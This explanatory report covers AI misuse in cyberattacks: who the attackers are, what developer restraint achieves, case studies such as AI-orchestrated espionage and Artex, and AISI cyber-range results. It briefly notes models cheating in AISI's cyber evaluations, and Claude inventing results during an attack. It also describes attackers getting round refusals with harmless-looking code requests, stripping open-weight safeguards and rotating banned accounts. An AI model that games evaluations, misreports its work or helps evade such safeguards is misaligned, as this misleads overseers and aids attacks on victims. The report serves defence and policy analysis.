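# Misuse of AI by states and criminals, and whether restraint by developers reduces it

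## Who misuses AI, and what can a developer hold back?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Most of the concern is about general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which can write software, operate other programs and answer technical questions in most sciences. Much of that concern is about people using them to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for AI misuse in cyberattacks and fraud as strong, with many recorded incidents, but the evidence it finds for catastrophic risks, which presumably include a biological attack, is mainly capability tests and expert judgement.

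Developers already hold back by training models to refuse certain requests, closing accounts, limiting some abilities to vetted customers and occasionally delaying a release. People disagree about whether any of this reduces attacks. Some think attackers lose their best tool, while others think they move to another model, another supplier or an older method, which researchers call displacement. The answer may differ between attackers. An intelligence service with its own engineers has better alternatives than a lone hacker with a stolen password, so it helps to know who the attackers are and what else they could use.

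### The actors

In computer security, a "threat actor" is any person, group or state body that carries out or plans an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer-security agency, ranked threat actors by skill in January 2024. It put highly capable states at the top. Below them came other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups, with less-skilled hackers-for-hire at the bottom.

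Intelligence services want secrets, lasting access to other countries' networks and sometimes the means to disrupt them. They have money, trained staff and time. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* by RUSI, a London defence think tank. He said the agency believed about 75% of them had links to states. That figure covers attacks with and without AI, and states are probably over-represented in attacks on infrastructure.

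States also hire hackers and buy spyware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists commercial spyware vendors alongside suspected state groups. It also describes an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. It is hard to tell from outside whether such people work for a state, sell to one, or hope to do either.

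Organised criminals want money, which they get by stealing data, selling it and extorting its owners. They can buy the skills and tools they lack, and have little reason to care whose model they use if it is cheap and works. Politically motivated individuals, or hacktivists, want to expose or embarrass an opponent and may have almost no budget. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media for a month with AI access that was entirely stolen.

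Terrorist groups want to cause deaths and fear. The main concern is that they could use AI to develop biological weapons, for which they would usually lack trained scientists. How much AI adds to this risk depends on whether it lets novices do what they could not do before or mainly makes existing experts more efficient. Researchers still disagree about this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts.

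### Products, downloads and home-built models

What a developer can deny these actors depends on whether they use a closed or an open-weight model. A closed model, such as Claude, runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. With an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone can download the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run or alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release options, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one published with its data and code. The important step is releasing the weights, because no one can recall them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind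 the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and links them to many misuse incidents.

Few attackers could build a strong model themselves. Commenting on a statement by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to stay with highly capable states, which have the money, data and expertise to adapt models or build dedicated systems. The firm expects most other groups to rely on commercial or open-source tools.

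Besides building a model or renting access to one, people can run an open-weight model that somebody else has released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the possible users of such a model into four tiers. Ordinary users run it unmodified with ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain it on a single machine. Professional teams can rework it fully and build systems around it, and well-resourced actors have computing power and expertise comparable to an AI company's. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and modify, which should concentrate the added risk among well-resourced actors. But they add that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary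 users to download.

Criminals depend on commercial products more than their own advertising suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google investigated Xanthorox, a toolkit sold underground as private, self-hosted AI, and found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. This dependence gives developers some leverage, though it is often indirect because many attackers reach the model through resellers who sell access without permission. In November 2026 the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

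### Uplift and marginal risk

Most of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning that it serves both good and bad ends. A company looking for a flaw in its software to repair it and an intruder looking for the same flaw may type nearly the same request. A developer that blocks both requests also makes it harder for the company to protect itself, so it is not always obvious that a dangerous ability should be withheld.

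Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other tools available. Anthropic breaks it down into speed (how fast an attacker works), scale (how many targets they attack) and depth (how far they get into each target). Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds, given what people can already do with other models, ordinary software and the internet.

Suppose a burglar can reach first-floor windows unaided and second-floor windows with a ladder. The ladder's uplift is one floor. If a household leaves its ladder out on a street where every garden has one just like it, the burglar still gains a floor by using it, but its marginal risk is close to zero because the burglar would otherwise have taken a neighbour's. If it is the only ladder on the street, its marginal risk equals the full uplift of one floor.

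The idea entered the debate about AI release largely through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
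4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia, for instance, only duplicates an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse analyses against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. They were judging the models of early 2024, which were far weaker at this work than those of 2026, so their method holds up better now than that finding.

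The framework has limits, several of which its authors acknowledged. It has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it cannot count dangers nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that risk can accumulate over a series of releases, with each adding an acceptable amount to what already exists but all of them together adding a great deal.

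A developer that withholds a model removes at most its marginal risk, the risk that the model would have added, unless other developers follow the example and withhold theirs. Someone who thinks releasing one more model does little harm should therefore also think that withholding it does little good, though the two claims often come from different people.

### What a developer can hold back

The most complete form of restraint is not to build a model, or to build it without a given ability. Nobody can steal, resell or retrain something that does not exist, so this choice works even against an intelligence service that would otherwise have stolen the weights. Such theft is a reasonable worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed case as of December 2025 but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. This form of restraint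 does not stop a state that trains its own model, or anyone satisfied with another developer's model.

A milder option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Users cannot recover knowledge the model never learned, though they can still supply it in documents. Filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This suggests that it suits biology better than hacking, because dangerous hacking skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming.

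Delaying the release of a finished model holds back nearly as many misusers as not building it, for as long as the delay lasts, but the weights exist and could be stolen. Criminals and hacktivists who rely on released products have to wait, and defenders can use the time to fix their systems. The delay doesn't hold back a state that has a comparable model of its own, and it stops holding back anyone else once another developer releases a model as good.

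Limited release gives a model to a few organisations first. Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, the company then widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the early stage, attackers could use the model only if they were among the partners or stole a partner's access. Publishing the weights made the model available to all four tiers of user at once.

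A developer can also restrict sensitive abilities permanently through verified access, which means checking who users are and what they want the ability for. This most hinders people who have no institution behind them, such as petty criminals, hacktivists and most members of terrorist groups. It is less effective against those who can borrow or fake a respectable identity. On paper, the Hunan student with a real security internship would look much like the researchers these schemes are meant to serve. Criminals also attack the vetted parties. Anthropic tracked a Russian-speaking group that attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that was not yet public. The group tried more than a dozen routes and failed. This is evidence in favour of limited access, although the only account of it comes from Anthropic itself.

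The remaining measures are safeguards in the narrower sense, meaning they apply to a model that people can already use. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can stop a user with little skill or patience. On a closed model, refusals also hinder more skilled attackers, who have to disguise what they are doing. On an open-weight model, anyone in the upper three tiers can remove the refusals with further training, so they restrict only people who use the model as published, and only until someone posts a copy without them.

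Developers can monitor their service to catch misuse as it happens, often with classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They can then ban the account. These measures can reach anyone who uses the service, including spies, and Anthropic banned accounts belonging to the Hunan group. But they require control over access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers lose them permanently when a model's weights become public. The measures also don't affect a state that runs its own model on its own machines. A banned user can open another account, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and cycle through them. An attacker with a stolen key appears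 in the logs as the legitimate customer.

### Cases, tests and assessments

Much of the public record of misuse comes from developers' own monitoring. A case reported by a developer, or by investigators called in after a break-in, shows that somebody did a particular thing with a particular kind of help, but not how common that is. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases, not typical ones. A case also doesn't show what the attacker could have done without AI. A general rise in attacks doesn't settle that either, since it may be due to AI, better detection or something unrelated.

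A developer sees only how its own service is used. Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. This is plausible, because those attackers have the least need for a commercial product that keeps logs. Often nobody monitors how open-weight models are used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of such models for evidence of safety. The absence is some evidence, but weak evidence, because the misuse would be so hard to detect.

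Controlled tests, unlike real cases, can show what difference the AI makes when everything else stays the same. In an uplift study, researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. Other tests measure the model alone. AISI, for example, tests models on a cyber range, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might not succeed against a well-defended company. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, because testers may fail to bring out everything it can do.

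Biology researchers tend to use harmless stand-in tasks because of legal limits and caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that earlier uplift studies had few participants and quickly became outdated. Even a good test cannot establish that anyone intends to misuse AI.

Official assessments draw on material that outsiders never see, so readers have to take the reasoning largely on trust. For the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, analysts combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. They can therefore assess intentions, as well as states that leave no trace in a company's logs. They express their conclusions as probabilities. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), for example, describes AI as "unlikely" to change hostile actors' basic goals and "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient.

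In early November 2026, Horne warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws that AI was helping to find, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both observations could be true if attackers were switching to AI faster than they were adding victims, but nobody can tell without the underlying counts.

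## How have states and criminals used AI in cyberattacks?

Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on people who misuse its models, and other developers have published similar reports. The best-known cases date from the summer of 2025 onwards, when attackers began to rely on AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running commands on a computer and using the results to decide what to do next. An agent can carry out much of an attack itself, rather than just advising a hacker as a chatbot does.

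### The first agent attacks

In July 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic (2025) called this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and leave the AI to write it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than encrypting the victims' files and selling back the key as in an ordinary ransomware attack. The Japan Times (2025) put the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, though Anthropic said some exceeded $500,000.

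Claude did a lot of the work inside the networks, but the criminal stayed closely involved. Anthropic later explained that the attacks began from remote-access systems that were already compromised, and that a human kept directing them after that.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that used its AI model, Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful break-ins. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important decisions, such as whether to go from studying a network to breaking into it. Claude did most of the rest, including finding weaknesses, exploiting them, collecting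 passwords and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a task that required only two to ten minutes of its human operator's time.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. AI could have added far less than that to what the group achieved, because ordinary scripts and a few more staff might have done much of the same work. The operators mostly used standard open-source security tools, and most of what they built themselves connected those tools to Claude.

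Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. After noticing the campaign, the company spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

### What outsiders could check

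Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November report. According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont said that it described off-the-shelf techniques and things people could already do with existing tools, and that it left little room for outside validation. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt", as quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

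One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces an attacker leaves behind, such as the addresses of the computers they worked from or signs of a particular tool. When one victim publishes these traces, other organisations can search their own records for them, and government agencies routinely release lists of them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without such a list, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too.

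The complaint about validation is strong, because only Anthropic has the logs and nobody outside the company can check the 80–90% figure. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it argued in the same report that defenders need models like Claude. The objection that the techniques were off-the-shelf is weaker, because Anthropic said much the same itself. It claimed that a few people could now run many attacks at once, which can be true even if every technique is old. The report also includes details that Anthropic would probably have left out of a pure advertisement, such as Claude inventing results, so exaggeration is a more plausible worry than outright fabrication.

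OpenAI had reached more modest conclusions a month earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers three groups of hackers whose accounts the company had closed:

- Russian-speaking users, apparently connected to criminal groups, who were developing malware to steal passwords and control other people's computers.
- Korean-speaking users whose activity resembled that of known North Korean hackers, although OpenAI could not confirm who they were.
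- Chinese-speaking users who wrote deceptive emails and repaired their hacking tools. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

All three groups had mainly added AI to their existing methods. The Chinese-speaking group, for instance, wanted to work faster and write more convincingly in other languages. OpenAI described it as technically competent but unsophisticated. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian-speaking users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of these groups abilities they could not have got from public sources. But it could not see what they did outside ChatGPT, so this finding concerns the help they received and is only weak evidence about the attacks that followed.

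The two companies disagree less than it seems, because OpenAI was asking whether attackers had gained new abilities, while Anthropic was describing how much labour they had handed over to AI. A group can save much labour without gaining new abilities. The products also differed. Claude Code ran hacking tools directly, whereas OpenAI said that nobody in the Russian-speaking case had used its models to do so.

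### A zero-day made with AI

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believes was the first zero-day exploit that a threat actor developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Such exploits are valuable because even an organisation that installs every update promptly has no fix for the flaw.

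A flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems let intruders who already had a valid password get past the second login check. Several well-known criminal actors had teamed up to use it against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began.

Google had not seen anyone develop the exploit, and it doesn't believe that the criminals used Gemini. It inferred AI's role from the code, which had a tidy textbook style, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was an error in the programmer's reasoning, which language models are good at spotting and conventional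 scanners tend to miss. The company says it has high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. That seems reasonable, though the case that AI helped find the flaw is weaker.

Google found that attackers mostly use AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, but some state groups had begun to use it on a larger scale. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. A group with suspected links to China used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Intruders linked to Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with malware that contained AI-written filler code, which helped to disguise its purpose.

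### Spies, thieves and students

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the most detailed public account of how different kinds of attackers use the same model. It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show the range:

| Attackers | Targets | What Anthropic says they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, development software for a drone's vision system, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
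| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies in several industries, including software suppliers with many business customers | Over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including companies and government agencies | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's live systems, and citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
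| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations and other entities, mainly connected to European politics | Internal access to at least 14, and about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform |

The hacktivist's 14 successes, compared with the handful that the Chinese state group managed in 2025, don't show that AI attacks have become more effective. The victims were different, and "target" can mean anything from a name in a plan to a network under attack. News coverage sometimes misses this distinction. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations that the spies had only researched or planned to attack.

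Anthropic's evidence on the Russian campaign agrees with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The spies used AI at nearly every stage, from building their tools to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They were especially interested in Ukrainian officials and in the companies that supply military drones. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which gave them a way to reach particular guests.

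The most worrying part is probably that the attackers' AI agents watched for detections and rebuilt the malware until security products no longer recognised it. Attackers normally have to spend time rewriting malware once a security company learns to recognise it, and this is one of the main ways defenders slow attacks down. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, now get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. But humans still chose each target. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks two months before Anthropic did, which gives this case some outside support.

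The criminal group ShinyHunters was already known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding money not to release it. AI seems to have made its suspected affiliates much faster. In one theft, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let software into an account without a password, from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another theft, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The criminals often didn't understand the networks they were in and relied on AI to find the valuable data.

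Some of the details come from the criminals' own boasts, such as their claim that they could remotely control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and extortionists have an obvious reason to exaggerate what they can do. The thefts are better established because Anthropic could watch much of the work.

The Chinese-speaking group used AI to search for flaws around the clock, including while its members were away. Much of the search targeted security products and network equipment, and one project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A model can report flaws that don't exist, but the group confirmed several in one major security product by testing them in its own lab. If even a few of the others were real, a small team was finding zero-days in bulk within months of Google's first case.

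The group's purpose is less clear. It had agents collecting public material on foreign militaries, and AI had scouted or attacked government networks in several regions, but the members concentrated their own hands-on work on victims inside China. That focus would be unusual for a foreign intelligence service, and it fits students building skills to sell at least as well as it fits spies under orders.

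Anthropic concludes from these cases that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded states and individuals, and that a sophisticated attack is no longer a sign of a sophisticated attacker. The best evidence is the hacktivist, a single person who found and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software, broke into more than a dozen organisations and built a search engine for the personal data of political opponents. But a selection of notable cases will make attackers look impressive. The company also admits that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Greater AI autonomy made attacks cheaper and more numerous, but not necessarily more severe.

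This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, including internet addresses and domain names the attackers had used. Defenders can search their records for them, which answers the main practical complaint about the 2025 report. They still can't check how much of the work Claude did, because an address in a victim's records shows that a particular computer connected to the network but not whether a person or a model was operating it.

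### Autumn 2026

By the autumn, much of the news came from government agencies and victims, who have no AI model to sell. They can see the damage, which developers often can't, but they often don't know which model the attackers used or how much it contributed to the attack.

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in a November 24 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It attributed the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Security professionals originally built them to test networks with the owner's permission. An attacker has to connect the framework to a separate model, such as a cheap open model or one reached through an illegal reseller.

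The frameworks work faster than a human attacker, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But Martin reported that the NCSC had seen them exploit only familiar weaknesses, and that it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks are also "noisy", meaning they generate so much activity that defenders can easily notice them, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be quieter. The consequences for victims ranged from outages to intruders gaining control of systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

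Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, Johnson reported. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker gave only basic instructions and the agent found and exploited a flaw within about 90 minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them, but its account agrees with the NCSC's.

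Agencies worried most about Artex, an open-source framework released in July 2026. In mid-November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using it against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors around the world. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to having high-level access in under three hours (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

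The most prominent victim was the European Commission. It detected an attack on October 22 and confirmed it four days later, but said nothing publicly until November 19, after Politico had reported it. Politico wrote that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified Artex as the tool. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said only that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. This was the first attack of this kind that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

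The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than 10 days. The Commission may have caused some of that disruption itself when it took several applications offline as a precaution. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole, and Regnier knew of no ransom demand. According to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), he declined to say who was responsible, how large the attack was or whether it had ended. AI was clearly involved, but nobody has publicly established what the attackers wanted or whether they got it.

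On December 5 the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) The FBI published a long list of internet addresses and other indicators. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies or the people responsible, and announced no arrests. Earlier that week CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

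Investigators can't always tell that an attack involved AI. The FBI looks for signs such as very fast decisions, immediate correction of failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some attacks also leave the name "artex" in the victim's records. These signs are most useful against people who run a framework without changing it. Investigators may not detect AI use by more careful attackers, or by those who used it only to prepare. They could also mistake a fast conventional program for an AI agent. The agencies are probably right that such attacks have increased, because several of them noticed the increase at about the same time, but any count they produced would be rough.

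### How much harm has AI done?

No public figure seems to exist for how many attacks have involved AI, what share of all attacks they make up, or how much they have cost. The published cases give some idea of what individual attackers have stolen, but adding them up would not produce a meaningful total. Developers' reports have gaps, some victims never discover the break-in, and others, like the Commission, wait weeks before telling the public.

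The damage is hard to value even in well-documented cases. A ransom demand of $500,000 costs the victim that much only if they pay, and refusing may cost more in repairs and lost business. The value of stolen drone software depends on whether Russia can use it, which may not become clear for years. The harm to people whose identity records or political opinions were taken depends on who ends up with the data.

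Outages are not a reliable measure either. The United States had widespread computer failures in autumn 2026, but officials attributed most of them to technical problems, according to Skinner. Johnson reported that some appeared to result from organisations hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, which is a defensive use of AI.

Many AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale without AI, and Russia was spying on Ukraine long before Claude existed. The speed of the recent thefts suggests that AI has added substantially to the harm, at least where criminals would otherwise have run out of time or skilled staff, but nobody has measured how much.

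## How much more capable does AI make a cyber attacker?

AI could help skilled attackers work faster and against more targets, let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to take years of training, or make possible attacks that nobody could manage before. Controlled tests are usually better than real cases for judging how much each of these matters.

### How AISI measures hacking ability

AISI grades its short tasks by how experienced a person would have to be to solve them. In each task the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. One set of 70 tasks has four levels:

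- Technical non-expert (18 tasks), for people with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst.
- Apprentice (25 tasks), for people with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity.
- Practitioner (19 tasks), for people with three to ten years.
- Expert (8 tasks), for people with more than ten years.

Someone who can solve all of these separately might still fail to break into a company, which takes dozens of steps that depend on one another. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, including the simulated company network with the 32-step attack, which it calls The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it and then take full control. AISI's estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours is rough, since an earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14. The paper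 also describes Cooling Tower, a range with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Step counts can make a model look closer to success than it is. The best attempt in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32.

Results also depend on how much work the model is allowed to do, which AISI measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, so an attacker could get better results just by spending more money.

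Results on AISI's ranges have improved quickly. The last three rows of the table are for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI first used in autumn 2026.

| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens, 16 with up to 100 million |
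| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 11 completed attempts, with a median time of 42.6 hours and cost of $429 |
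| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | Solved in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168 |

### The jump in April 2026

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a year later, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second soon afterwards.

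AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, for example, should succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, nearly a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

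The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disagrees that there was a jump and argues that the latest models' gains are in line with long-term trends. It points to a forecast from early 2025 that roughly predicted the scores on a software engineering test a year later, but that is weak evidence about hacking in particular. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Even if Epoch is right, a model like Mythos Preview would have arrived by about November 2026 if progress had followed the trend, so the disagreement matters less for anyone planning several years ahead.

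Epoch's more useful finding is that the jump was uneven. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits for flaws, but less clearly better at finding the flaws, which an attacker has to do first. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level in May 2026, but Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a search on that scale with an older model might also have found many of these flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

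AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and any cheating the testers missed could inflate the scores. But cheating is unlikely to explain a change this large, since Epoch found the same jump in exploit development using many benchmarks that AISI did not design.

### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI and the NCSC announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

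Unlike the older ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route to full control, and its security controls are stronger, so the models had to find weaknesses its designers did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says they did this without human help. They formed and tested theories about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

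The test was still easier in several ways than attacking a well-defended company. On The Last Ones, nobody defends the network and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no security team to respond to an intruder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the result therefore doesn't show whether the models could go unnoticed, keep their access or do serious harm in a working company. Zero Energy is also small for a company network, with no cloud services or users, which leaves an attacker less to search but also fewer ways to get in.

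A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so none of these range results shows a model breaking into a network from outside. In practice, that first step is often the easy part. Several of the attackers Anthropic caught started with stolen passwords or login tokens, and a model that can take over a network from there would be valuable to them. AISI plans to test breaking in and moving through a network separately in the next version.

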